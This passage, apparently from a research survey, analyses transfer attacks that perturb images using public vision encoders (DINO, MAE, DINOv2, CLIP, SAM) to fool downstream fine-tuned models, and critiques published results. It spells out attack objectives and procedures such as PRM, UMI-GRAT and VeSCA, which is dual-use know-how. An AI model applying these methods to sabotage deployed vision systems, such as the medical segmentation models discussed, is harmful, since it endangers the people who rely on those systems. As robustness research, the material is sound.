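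Part of the disagreement between the rankings could be noise from the attacker's choice of images. Zhou and colleagues repeated the perturbation attack with STL10 and traffic signs as the attacker's images. The new ranking has a correlation of 0.67 with the old one for CIFAR10 encoders and 0.47 for ImageNet encoders, so the order shifts with the attacker's images, though much less than with the pretraining data. Individual encoders can still change a great deal, as with VICReg pretrained on CIFAR10, whose average rate fell from 85.24% to 66.96%.

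The two sets of encoders may differ in more than their pretraining images. Both sets came from solo-learn, a public library whose training settings may differ between datasets. Zhou and colleagues also resized every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which seems to have suited the ImageNet encoders less. On clean STL10 images, the downstream models reached 61% to 66% accuracy with ImageNet encoders and 78% to 85% with CIFAR10 encoders.

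### The most vulnerable layers

Zheng and colleagues attacked each of the 12 layers of their encoders separately and found that token similarity fell most in different layers for different pretraining methods. For MAE, it generally fell fastest and furthest in layers 1 to 3. Similarity was lowest in layers 7 to 9 for DINO and in layers 11 and 12 for AugReg.

Attacking the middle layers caused more errors in fully fine-tuned models for both AugReg and DINO. AugReg's last layers are thus the easiest to disturb in the public encoder but not the best target for transfer. This could be because fine-tuning tends to change the last layers most, as Ban and Dong's weight measurements suggest.

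Published success rates depend heavily on where the weakness is. The next table gives the average error rates on ten tasks after full fine-tuning, along with the layers each attack targets.

| Attack | MAE (%) | DINO (%) | AugReg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, early layers | 94.74 | 23.02 | 34.39 |
| NRDM, layer 8 | 71.41 | 82.47 | 93.60 |
| DTA, selected layers | 94.77 | 88.13 | 96.44 |
| No attack | 17.6 | 11.7 | 13.4 |

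Judged by the universal attack alone, DINO looks by far the safest choice and MAE the most dangerous, but MAE looks safest judged by NRDM alone. DTA damages all three severely, so a low success rate under another attack may only mean that the attack targeted the wrong layer. DTA's lower success rate against DINO comes mostly from house numbers and CIFAR10, and it is above 89% on each of the other eight tasks.

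Zheng and colleagues suggest that supervised encoders are more vulnerable in the middle and deep layers, and recent self-supervised encoders in the shallow layers. Their own results contradict the claim about self-supervised encoders, since DINO is self-supervised and its most vulnerable layers are in the middle.

Cosine similarity may distort comparisons between layers and encoders. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, found that the average feature vector of several encoders, including a DINO ViT-base, lies far from zero. Suppose the average is (3, 0) and an attack changes an image's features from (3, 1) to (3, −1). The cosine similarity is 0.8, even though the image's difference from the average has reversed. Subtracting the average first gives −1. Zheng and colleagues do not subtract it, so some layers may look more stable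 than they are. When Pulfer and colleagues subtracted the average in last-layer attacks on four encoders, accuracy under attack was only 0.2 to 3 points lower than without the subtraction.

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked each layer of a small DINOv2 encoder. DINOv2 is a successor to DINO that adds a masked-patch objective and a larger, curated training set of images. The downstream model, a frozen encoder with a linear head, had a clean accuracy of 96.3%. Attacking the patch tokens (those that represent parts of the image) cut accuracy to 18.7% at layer 3, 72.6% at layer 5, 9.8% at layer 8 and 0.1% at layer 12. DINOv2 is thus vulnerable near the start and more so towards the end, with more resistant layers in between. The masked objective might explain the early vulnerability, but Pulfer and colleagues do not explain the pattern. The attack on layer 12 is unsurprisingly strong, because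 the head takes its input directly from that layer.

### DINOv2 and SigLIP

Pulfer and colleagues limited their perturbations to a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of 2.55 brightness steps per pixel. An attack that used Zheng and colleagues' full budget of 10/255 on every pixel would change the image about four times as much.

Even with this small change, their attack on the output of frozen ViT-base encoders nearly always succeeded. They tested it on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, using linear heads trained on all of ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 0.2% for DINOv2, from 85.0% to 5.4% for DINO, from 71.5% to 6.2% for MAE, and from 85.8% to 9.9% for MSN, which combines masking with view matching. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), by three of the same researchers, also reports a total loss of performance for DINOv2 in classification and segmentation.

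They then applied perturbations crafted on the public encoders to versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Encoder | Frozen (%) | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

The comparison of linear probing with full fine-tuning is direct but covers only one task. LoRA recovered little accuracy, while full fine-tuning removed most of the attack's effect. The fully fine-tuned MAE model was more accurate under attack than the frozen MAE model was on clean images. Without the fine-tuned models' clean accuracies, we cannot tell which encoder passed on the most vulnerability.

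The result for MAE differs greatly from that of Zheng and colleagues, whose attack caused a 94.77% error rate after full fine-tuning. The smaller perturbation is one likely reason. Another is the choice of layer, since an attack on the output does not target the early layers where MAE is weak and depends on the layers that fine-tuning usually changes most. Fine-tuning on more than a million ImageNet images may also have changed the weights more than training on the smaller downstream datasets did.

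DINOv2 is harder to attack in some tests than in others. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) compares attacks on synthetic-image detectors built on frozen CLIP, Swin and DINOv2 encoders. Against DINOv2, neither the paper's own attack nor standard projected gradient descent succeeded more than 62% of the time. An attack can therefore differ between tasks in how much it damages features and how often it changes an answer, even when the encoder stays frozen.

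SigLIP learns from images and captions, like CLIP, but with a different loss. It is the image encoder in PaliGemma, a model that writes captions and answers questions about images. Pulfer and colleagues attacked this encoder without using PaliGemma's language model. CIDEr, a score that compares captions with human-written ones, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy fell less on yes/no questions, from 95.9% to 76.0%, than on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, where it fell from 76.9% to 41.6%.

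These results show that SigLIP is vulnerable, but they do not show whether its loss makes it more or less vulnerable than CLIP. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026), SigLIP behaved much like ordinary CLIP encoders under targeted attacks. According to the paper, the encoders differ in objective, scale and training recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. A limited search found no comparable measurements for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

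### Loss, data and architecture

Published encoders usually differ in several ways at once. DINOv2 lost more of its accuracy than DINO in the test on frozen encoders, but the two also differ in their loss, training images and patch size (14 pixels wide for DINOv2 and 16 for DINO). The three ViT-base encoders of Zheng and colleagues are better matched because they share an architecture and a pretraining dataset. Neither of these can explain why the encoders are weak at different depths, but differences in image augmentation or training length could.

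Encoders from the same family can also differ widely. Under the strongest version of Ban and Dong's attack, the error rate was 18 points higher for the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50 than for the MoCo ResNet-50, although both were pretrained on ImageNet with contrastive methods. The details of the training recipe may therefore matter as much as the family, but the exact gap is uncertain because the clean accuracy for MoCo is missing.

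Masked pretraining methods also differ in what they reconstruct. Some reconstruct pixels, while MaskFeat reconstructs a description of the edges in each patch. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) identifies this choice of target as a key factor in the robustness of fine-tuned models. MAE's results may therefore not apply to other masked methods.

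*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised models with one supervised model. The self-supervised models were generally more robust with linear probing, but the gap narrowed considerably after fine-tuning. The study concerns adversarial robustness in general, not transfer from the public encoder, and one supervised model cannot represent all supervised training.

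### Model size

Zheng and colleagues compared small, base and large vision transformers, all pretrained with AugReg and fully fine-tuned on four datasets. For DTA they report average error rates of 93.07% for the small model, 88.25% for the base model and 75.25% for the large one. These results suggest that models get steadily safer as they get larger, but the figures for the base model do not match the paper's main results.

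In the size comparison, the universal attack's rates for the base model are the same as those for the DINO encoder in the main results, so they almost certainly belong to DINO. DTA's average for the base model also differs from the 95.15% in the main results for AugReg on the same four datasets. The next table shows both versions.

| Attack | Small (%) | Base, size comparison (%) | Base, main results (%) | Large (%) |
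|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 93.07 | 88.25 | 95.15 | 75.25 |
| NRDM | 74.41 | 91.15 | 91.15 | 58.23 |
| Universal | 16.78 | 20.66 | 35.28 | 4.75 |

In the main results, the base model is the most vulnerable under all three attacks and the large model the least. Vulnerability does not decline steadily with size. The large model's lower rates may partly reflect the attack settings. DTA attacks four layers in its final stage, which is a third of the layers in a base model but only a sixth of the 24 in a standard large one.

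Size gave frozen DINOv2 encoders little protection. Pulfer and colleagues tested image retrieval on photos of Oxford buildings, again at 40 decibels. On the easy queries, mean average precision fell from 82.1% to 0.6% for the small model, from 85.7% to 1.6% for the base model and from 87.9% to 1.0% for the large one. For the giant model, which has more than a billion weights, it fell from 85.2% to 7.4%. Across the wider set of encoders, they found that attacks worked better on smaller models, which they attributed to those models having fewer features.

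A larger encoder can even do worse. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested three sizes of DINOv2 at an attack budget of 8/255 on the task of finding product defects from a few normal examples. The small encoder performed best, and its lead over the larger ones was wider under attack than on clean images. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small input changes into larger feature shifts. But all three models had a defence switched on, so the result may partly reflect how well that defence works with each size.

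## Attacks built on CLIP and SAM

Developers build many vision systems on CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, or on SAM (Segment Anything Model), which learns to outline objects. These systems caption photos, answer questions or mark tumours and roads, so their heads differ from one another far more than the classifiers in most of the experiments above do. An attacker who knows only the encoder has to damage features that all these heads rely on.

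### How systems use CLIP's image encoder

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get vectors that point in similar directions. To classify images without further training, a developer writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns each image to the class whose phrase vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. The text vectors therefore act as a linear head. Because the text encoder is also public, anyone who guesses the class names can compute this head, whereas the head of a linear probe is private. An attacker may not need the head, since Silva and colleagues cut the accuracy of two CLIP models on 1,000 ImageNet images to zero at a budget of 8/255 without using any text.

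Larger systems often use the features of image patches as well. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about images, keep the encoder frozen and pass its patch features to a language model. Open-vocabulary segmentation models, which outline objects from any list of names, compare regions of the image with text vectors. Of these, FC-CLIP keeps the encoder frozen, CAT-Seg retrains parts of the encoder's attention layers, and SED retrains the whole image encoder at a low learning rate. The CLIP classifiers that Ban and Dong attacked were also fully fine-tuned. Some detectors of synthetic images also use CLIP, and some developers use an adversarially fine-tuned version of it.

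An attack on the image vector suits classification and retrieval systems, which use only that vector. An attack on the patch features also affects systems that use single regions, and the attacker doesn't have to know which region matters. An attacker who has captions can instead target the match between image and text. *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does this with one visible patch that makes images less similar to their matching text. The models it attacks keep CLIP's encoder.

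### Turning every patch away from its original

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, attacked the patch features with a method called Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM). It minimises

L = Σ_l Σ_p cos( f^l(x)_p , f^l(x′)_p ),

where f^l(x)_p is the feature vector of patch p at layer l and x′ is the attacked image. The Downstream Transfer Attack uses the same token similarity but selects a few layers, while PRM adds up all of them. A convolutional network has no tokens, so Hu and colleagues treat the feature values at each position as the patch vector. The attack takes 250 steps within a budget of 8/255. It also resizes the image at random during the search, by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, because victims process images at different sizes.

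Hu and colleagues compared variants of the attack on seven versions of three segmentation models, using COCO-Stuff as the test set. The average mIoU on clean images was 53.0. When the attacker used CLIP's ViT-B/16, PRM reduced it to 19.9. Attacking only layer 6 reduced it to 26.1, attacking only the last layer to 31.8, and attacking only the token that summarises the whole image to 38.7. One likely reason PRM reduced it most is that the victim models take their features from different layers.

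Treating patches separately also mattered. Joining all patches of a layer into one vector before computing the cosine left an average of 30.1, and replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance left 42.3. Joining the patches made little difference when the attacker used CLIP's ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional encoder, where the average was 11.2 with separate patches and 12.3 with joined ones.

The main tests covered eleven segmentation models, six object detectors and three captioning models, two of which also answered questions. Under the attack built on ConvNeXt-L, the detectors kept an average of 29% of their clean score for the classes they were trained to detect and 14% for new classes. Hu and colleagues expected this difference, because the detectors rely more on CLIP for classes they were not trained to detect.

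Question answering was the least affected task. The attack from ViT-B/16 reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 54.1% to 37.6% and OpenFlamingo's from 31.9% to 20.8%. Damage to the image features may have less effect on this task because models can guess many answers from the wording of the question. LLaVA's captions deteriorated more, with CIDEr falling from 106.9 to 57.0.

### Which targets shared the attacker's weights

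Hu and colleagues present these results as evidence that downstream models inherit CLIP's weaknesses. Inheritance requires the target to have weights from the encoder the attacker used, and only some targets do. The next table gives the mIoU of five segmentation models on another dataset, Pascal Context.

| Target | Image encoder | Clean | Attack from ViT-B/16 | Attack from ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
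| SAN | ViT-B, frozen | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| CAT-Seg | ViT-B, partly tuned | 57.4 | 6.64 | 25.15 |
| FC-CLIP | ConvNeXt-L, frozen | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| SED | ConvNeXt-L, tuned | 60.87 | 26.11 | 10.44 |
| FC-CLIP | ResNet-50, frozen | 51.80 | 8.79 | 5.97 |

The attack from ViT-B/16 was about equally damaging to SAN and CAT-Seg, whose encoders have the same design but may have different weights. OpenAI trained the original CLIP models on a private dataset, and other researchers later trained similar models on LAION, a public collection of images and captions. In one comparison, Hu and colleagues label their own encoders as LAION-trained, while the standard versions of SAN and CAT-Seg start from OpenAI's weights. If the label is right, the first two rows show transfer between separately trained encoders.

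The ConvNeXt-L targets are more likely to have inherited the attacker's weights. OpenAI never released a CLIP of this design, so FC-CLIP and SED probably started from the attacker's encoder or a closely related one. The attack removed 98% of the score of FC-CLIP, which keeps its encoder frozen, and 83% of the score of SED, which tunes it. When Hu and colleagues left out the random resizing, the gap on COCO-Stuff became much wider. FC-CLIP fell from 63.22 to 0.00, but SED fell only from 49.57 to 35.35. Tuning the encoder may have weakened an attack fitted closely to the public weights, although SED may also scale its images differently.

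The ResNet-50 in the last row can't share weights with either of the attacker's encoders, yet the attacks removed 83% and 88% of its score. The captioning and question-answering systems also used different architectures from the attacker's encoders. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo used a ViT-L, and CapDec, the third captioning model, used a larger ResNet. These systems kept weights from CLIP encoders other than the one the attacker held, so their results show transfer within the CLIP family rather than through inherited weights.

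The detection results are also uncertain evidence of inheritance. Hu and colleagues list ViT-B/16 for five of the six detectors, but the attack from ConvNeXt-L damaged all five more than the attack from ViT-B/16 did. At least one of them, Detic, normally takes only text vectors from CLIP and processes images with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. The listed ViT-B/16 may therefore have supplied only the text vectors.

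### Perturbations from encoders other than CLIP

To see how much CLIP's training contributed, Hu and colleagues also ran PRM on encoders of the same two designs trained to classify ImageNet images, and on a CLIP ConvNeXt-L fine-tuned on ImageNet. The averages below are for the same seven segmentation models on COCO-Stuff.

| Encoder the attacker used | Average mIoU of the victims |
|---|---|
| No attack | 53.0 |
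| ViT-B, CLIP | 19.9 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet classifier | 36.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | 11.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet classifier | 31.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 10.8 |

Perturbations from the ImageNet classifiers caused about half the drop that perturbations from CLIP did. The classifiers differ from CLIP in both training data and objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap.

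The last row reverses the usual experiment. The attacker has a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the victims are built on CLIP models without that fine-tuning. The attack was about as strong as before. It reduced the score of FC-CLIP with ConvNeXt-L to 1.56, compared with 0.62 for the attack from the original encoder and 40.40 for the one from the ImageNet classifier. The fine-tuning evidently left most of the shared weakness in place.

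Access to a finished downstream model was less useful than access to the public encoder. Hu and colleagues also attacked SAN through its own training loss, using the correct labels, and tested the resulting images on CAT-Seg with ViT-B. On Pascal Context, CAT-Seg kept an mIoU of 38.84, compared with 6.64 under PRM.

### Redirecting attention

In a transformer, each token collects information from the others, and an attention matrix A holds the weight it gives to each of them. Silva and colleagues attack these weights in the last layer by minimising

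L_attn = Σ_h 1/(T − 1)² · Σ_r Σ_c A_h,r,c · A′_h,r,c,

where A and A′ are the matrices for the clean and attacked images, h runs over the layer's attention heads, and r and c run over the T − 1 patch tokens. Suppose a token gives three patches the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the attack leaves them unchanged, the products add up to 0.66. If it moves the large weight to the last patch, they add up to 0.17. The loss therefore rewards the attacker for drawing attention to patches that the model would normally ignore.

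The full attack combines this loss with a term for the distance between the clean and attacked embeddings. As printed, the formula minimises that distance, which would keep the embeddings close. The attack's success suggests that the code maximises it instead.

Silva and colleagues used a CLIP ViT-L to perturb images so that BLIP-2, a model that connects an image encoder to a language model, would caption them badly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr, a caption-quality score, from 129.1 to 7.2 on 1,000 COCO images. The score fell to 7.9 when the attack used only its attention loss and to 19.4 when it used only its embedding term. SGA and Co-Attack, two earlier attacks that use the match between image and text, lowered the score to 88.1 and 98.1.

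Whether BLIP-2 inherited this weakness depends on which version Silva and colleagues tested. They name one whose ViT-L encoder uses CLIP's frozen weights, but they also link to one with a larger encoder from a separate training run. The size of the drop makes the ViT-L version more likely, since Hu and colleagues' attack from a smaller CLIP encoder, with the same budget, removed only about half of LLaVA's score.

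The attack also works on DINOv2, again with downstream models that use the attacked backbone. With a ViT-B, segmentation mIoU fell from 0.450 to 0.009, compared with 0.010 for an attack that used the segmentation head. In depth estimation, the typical error rose from 0.46 to 1.34, while an attack with access to the depth head raised it to 2.74. For both tasks, attacking attention did more damage than attacking embeddings, probably because the tasks depend on how parts of the image relate.

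Transfer to independent models was weak. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and tested them on a CLIP model with a ResNet-101 and on ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models trained separately from CLIP. When the models retrieved captions for images from Flickr30K, a set of captioned photos, the top-ranked caption was wrong in 2.4% of cases for ALBEF, 5.5% for TCL and 6.4% for the ResNet-101 model, compared with 99.1% for the attacked model. None of the three targets had weights from the attacked encoder, so even a high rate would not have shown that they inherited a vulnerability from it.

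Several differences probably explain why PRM, by contrast, did severe damage across CLIP designs. PRM attacks every layer and resizes the image during the search. Silva and colleagues also used a perturbation budget of only 2/255 in their main retrieval tests and may have kept it for the transfer tests.

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied why perturbations made on CLIP often fail against large vision-language models with different encoders. To succeed, a perturbation has to change the features of the victim's encoder, and those changes have to alter the language model's output. They identified the fifth of an image's patches that mattered most to each model, and measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either set. The overlap between CLIP's ViT-L and LLaVA was 0.112, about what two randomly chosen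 fifths would give (0.04/0.36, or 0.111). Selecting the patches that best match a caption raised the overlap with LLaVA to 0.223.

The chance-level overlap shows that the CLIP encoder's attention maps are a poor guide to the patches that LLaVA's answer depends on. It can't mean that a perturbation made on the encoder would leave LLaVA's features unchanged, because LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP ViT-L.

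Zhang and colleagues' attack concentrates the perturbation on patches that match a caption. Its budget ε limits the average change over all pixels. If the attacker spread half the budget evenly and put the other half on a fifth of the image, the pixels in that fifth could change by 3ε. The attack's results are therefore not directly comparable with those of attacks that limit every pixel to ε.

### A common starting pattern for SAM

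SAM consists of a large image encoder, a small encoder for prompts such as points or boxes, and a small decoder that outlines the object the prompt indicates. Its developers trained it on SA-1B, a large collection of images with outlined regions. Developers who adapt SAM to a new task usually tune the image encoder and retrain the decoder.

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang et al., 2024) attacks three models fine-tuned from SAM, using SAM's public image encoder. One outlines organs in CT scans and uses a ViT-B encoder adapted with LoRA. The other two outline shadows and camouflaged objects, and use a larger ViT-H encoder with adapters. All three have fully retrained decoders.

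The attack, called UMI-GRAT, begins with a universal pattern that the attacker prepares in advance. Xia and colleagues computed it on the public ViT-H encoder with 10,000 images from ImageNet and 10,000 from SA-1B. For each image, they updated the current pattern δ as follows:

1. Starting from δ, take five gradient steps that move the attacked image's features further from the clean ones.
2. Starting again from δ, find the smallest addition that pushes the feature distance past a fixed threshold.
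3. Replace δ with the average of the two results.

Step 1 favours patterns that quickly become strong when adjusted to a new image, and step 2 favours patterns that already work on most images. The attacker makes seven passes through the collection to produce the final pattern. For each new victim image, the attacker first adjusts the pattern in one step meant to bring the image's average features closer to those of natural images, then takes ten more steps within a budget of 10/255. This last stage took 0.36 seconds per image, compared with 0.32 for the basic attack.

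### Why gradients on public SAM point the wrong way

The attacker computes gradients on the public encoder, but the best direction for the attack depends on the fine-tuned one. Xia and colleagues derived the difference with the chain rule. Let F_i be the Jacobian of layer i in the public encoder and H_i the change that fine-tuning makes to it. If g is the gradient of the feature distance with respect to the last layer's output, the two gradients with respect to the image are

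attacker's gradient = g · F_m ⋯ F₂F₁,

ideal gradient = g · (F_m + H_m) ⋯ (F₂ + H₂)(F₁ + H₁).

For an encoder with two layers, the difference is

g · (F₂H₁ + H₂F₁ + H₂H₁).

Every change H_i is multiplied by the Jacobians of the other layers, so a small change in one layer can have a large effect on the gradient.

The derivation shows that the gradients generally differ, but not that the difference harms the attack. If fine-tuning made every Jacobian 10% larger, so that H_i = 0.1·F_i, the gradient would become longer without changing direction, and an attack that uses only the gradient's sign would take the same steps. The formula also evaluates both gradients at the victim's internal features. The attacker doesn't have these and computes the F_i at the public encoder's features instead, so in practice the F_i would differ too.

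To make the attack less sensitive to the unknown H_i, Xia and colleagues replaced them with random noise scaled by the public Jacobians. After simplifying, they arrived at a loss that the attacker maximises:

L = ‖ Δ_m + 1/(m − 1) · Σ_{i<m} ε_i · Δ_i ‖,

where Δ_i is the difference between attacked and clean features at layer i and ε_i is Gaussian noise. The simplification is loose. An ordinary first-order expansion would multiply each noise term by the Jacobians of the later layers, but these are missing from their formula.

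The average of this loss gives a simpler explanation of why it works. If the noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and the norm is the squared Euclidean one, the average is

‖Δ_m‖² + σ²/(m − 1)² · Σ_{i<m} ‖Δ_i‖².

The objective therefore rewards damage to every layer, much as in PRM. Part of the benefit may come from this wider target rather than from simulating fine-tuning realistically. Maximising the second expression directly, without noise, would show how much the randomness adds.

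### Results on medical scans, shadows and camouflage

The medical results use the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted and true regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. The shadow results use the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels. The camouflaged object results use a structural similarity score, which is higher for better outlines. The camouflage figures below are for COD10K, the largest of three test sets.

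| Task | Clean | Basic attack | Best earlier attack | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs, Dice score | 81.88 | 40.83 | 25.7 | 5.22 |
| Shadows, balanced error (%) | 1.43 | 4.31 | 5.20 | 12.46 |
| Camouflaged objects, similarity | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.360 |

UMI-GRAT made the medical model nearly useless but did much less damage to the shadow-detection model. Although that model's balanced error rose ninefold, it reached only 12.46%, so the model still classified most pixels correctly. A model that marked no shadows at all would have an error of 50%. Combining UMI-GRAT with another attack, PGN, raised the error to 33.98%, but the same combination averaged only 16.41% in five repeat runs on a subset of the images.

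UMI-GRAT had almost no advantage on camouflaged objects, because simpler attacks already caused most of the drop in performance. ILPD, an earlier attack on intermediate features, reduced the similarity score more than UMI-GRAT did on two of the test sets. On CAMO, for example, the score fell to 0.310 under ILPD and 0.329 under UMI-GRAT.

Adding only the noisy loss to the basic attack reduced the medical model's Dice score from 40.83 to 6.34, and adding only the universal pattern reduced it to 37.54. The pattern may have helped little because it came from the ViT-H encoder, while the medical model uses a ViT-B. On camouflaged objects, the universal pattern helped more than the noisy loss, though both effects were small.

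### Searching for a whole region of attacks

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeSCA, an attack that looks for a region in which almost every image damages SAM's features, then picks one at random. The idea is that such a region is more likely than a single perturbed image to overlap with the images that fool the downstream model.

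The region consists of simplices, shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra whose points are all weighted averages of their corners. Here each corner is an attacked version of the same image. If all corners are within the budget, so are the points between them, because the average of several changes can't exceed the largest of them. VeSCA builds four simplices with four corners each:

1. Find a first attacked image whose SAM features are far from those of the clean image but close to the average features of 40 images from SA-1B.
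2. Cut this image into small patches, then rotate and rearrange them at random to obtain starting corners for the other simplices.
3. Add the remaining corners one at a time. Each new corner starts at the centre of the existing ones and moves for ten steps.
4. Draw a random point from the finished simplices and use it as the attacked image.

In step 3, once a simplex has at least three corners, the attacker maximises

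average feature distance over the simplex + λ · log(volume of the simplex).

Without the volume term, all corners could move to the same point, and the search would return a single perturbation after all.

Qin and colleagues compared VeSCA with UMI-GRAT and six other attacks, again using a perturbation budget of 10/255. They tested the attacks on original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned SAM encoders. By elimination, the fully fine-tuned encoder is the one in SAM-Road, a model that maps road networks from aerial images.

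| Target | SAM's encoder | Measure | Clean | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | adapters | balanced error (%) | 1.01 | 11.96 | 13.23 |
| Camouflage (CAMO) | adapters | similarity | 0.847 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
| SAM-Road | fully tuned | recall (%) | 67.9 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Grounded SAM | unchanged | average precision (%) | 51.3 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

VeSCA had the strongest effect on every target, but its lead is small. On SAM-Road, recall was 2.9 percentage points lower under VeSCA than under UMI-GRAT, which Qin and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 12.7%. VeSCA also takes about 130 optimisation steps per image, while Xia and colleagues ran UMI-GRAT and the attacks they compared it with for ten, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

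The simplices seem to contribute less than the choice of the first corner. On shadows, the simplices raised the balanced error to 6.26% without the SA-1B images and to 13.23% with them. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the SA-1B images making SAM's gradients more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Alternatively, features close to the average may contain little information about what is in the image.

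### How the adaptations compare

Frozen weights alone do not determine how vulnerable a SAM system is. Grounded SAM uses the public encoder unchanged but kept 56% of its clean score under VeSCA, while the fully tuned SAM-Road kept only 30%. Grounded SAM relies on a separate network to find objects before SAM outlines them, and a perturbation made for SAM's encoder may barely affect that network. FC-CLIP, which has no second image encoder and uses the same weights as the attacker, lost nearly all of its score. The two SAM scores measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

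Models adapted in the same way can also differ widely in how vulnerable they are. The shadow and camouflage models both use a ViT-H encoder with adapters, but the basic attack cut the camouflage model's similarity score by more than half and had little effect on the shadow model. Xia and colleagues found that the basic attack shifted features considerably less in the medical and shadow encoders than in the public encoder, but almost as much in the camouflage encoder. They point out that camouflage photos resemble the natural images SAM was trained on and that the task is close to SAM's original one. Adapting an encoder to a more distant task probably changes its response to the attack more, even if the number of trained weights is similar.

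Full fine-tuning did not remove the weakness in either CLIP or SAM. Even the basic attack cut SAM-Road's recall from 67.9% to 34.1%, and the fully tuned CLIP models in Ban and Dong's tests had very high error rates.

How much protection an adaptation seems to give also depends on the attack. PRM attacks crafted on ConvNeXt-L cut SED's COCO-Stuff score by 29% without random resizing and by 89% with it. The basic attack cut the LoRA-adapted medical model's Dice score by half, and UMI-GRAT cut it by 94%, although both attacks started from public SAM weights and had the same pixel budget.

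## How much transfer depends on shared weights

A perturbation made on a public encoder can fool a fine-tuned model that shares no weights with that encoder, because adversarial examples also transfer between unrelated networks. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, cite two early findings that adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs trained on the same dataset, and between networks trained on separate datasets.

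To tell how much of a fine-tuned model's weakness came from the public weights, we need to know how well the same attack works when the attacker makes the perturbation on an encoder the model was not fine-tuned from. A 90% error rate on the fine-tuned model doesn't show this by itself.

### A comparison that would show inheritance

The test needs one fine-tuned model, one set of images that the model classifies correctly, and three perturbations with the same budget:

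1. a perturbation made on the model's parent, the public encoder it was fine-tuned from
2. a perturbation made by the same attack on a separately trained encoder with the same architecture, ideally with the same pretraining images and method but different random starting weights
3. random noise

Suppose the model gets 80% of the images wrong with the first perturbation, 35% with the second and 5% with the third. The 5% measures how sensitive the model is to any change of this size. The 30-point difference between the second and third measures the weakness that the model shares with other encoders of the same design and training. The 45-point difference between the first and second is what the attacker gains from having the model's actual parent. Only these 45 points are evidence of inherited vulnerability, so attributing all 80% to the public weights would overstate their effect by more than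 three quarters.

The linear case from the comparison of fine-tuning methods shows why the three rates should differ. There, the attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the public encoder's slope, and the victim has its own slopes g′. Let p be the share of the total Σ|g′_i| that lies at pixels where the attacker's sign matches the victim's. The victim's feature then shifts by

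ε · (2p − 1) · Σ|g′_i|.

If the parent's signs match at p = 0.9, the attack achieves 80% of the largest possible shift. If an unrelated encoder's signs match at p = 0.6, it achieves 20%. Random signs match at about p = 0.5, and for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with slopes of equal size, they typically produce about 1/388 of the largest shift. Beating random noise is therefore easy and shows only that the attacker's signs match more often than chance. Noise can still substantially increase a fragile model's errors. In the experiment by Abdelkader and colleagues, it accounted for about half of the increase.

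Comparing the parent encoder with an unrelated one can mislead if both encoders' perturbations push the error rate close to the collapse level, because the gap between them is then uninformative. It can also mislead if the unrelated encoder is a poor source of perturbations in general, which would make the parent look more important than it is. Testing both encoders against models built on each of them guards against the second problem, because a poor source does badly against both sets of models.

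### Networks with and without a common ancestor

Zhang and colleagues used a similar design, but they varied the target and kept the source of the perturbation fixed. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used it to attack three networks of the same architecture trained to classify digits from another set, USPS. The first target started from random weights. The second started from a network trained on photographed house numbers, as did the attacker's network. The third was fine-tuned from the attacker's network.

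The attack took a single gradient step with a budget equivalent to 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1. It used only images that the target had classified correctly.

| Target network | Correct answers broken (%) |
|---|---|
| Started from random weights | under 20 |
| Shared an ancestor with the attacker's network | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuned from the attacker's network | 82.5 |

The gap between the first and last rows is more than 62 points. General fragility is unlikely to explain it, because fine-tuned networks resisted direct attacks better than networks trained from scratch. On a related task, accuracy under a direct attack was 84.96% for the fine-tuned network and 50.86% for the network trained from scratch. But the direct attack used only one step and may have been weak. On the USPS task, perturbations computed on the parent did more damage to the fine-tuned network than the same one-step attack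 computed on the fine-tuned network itself.

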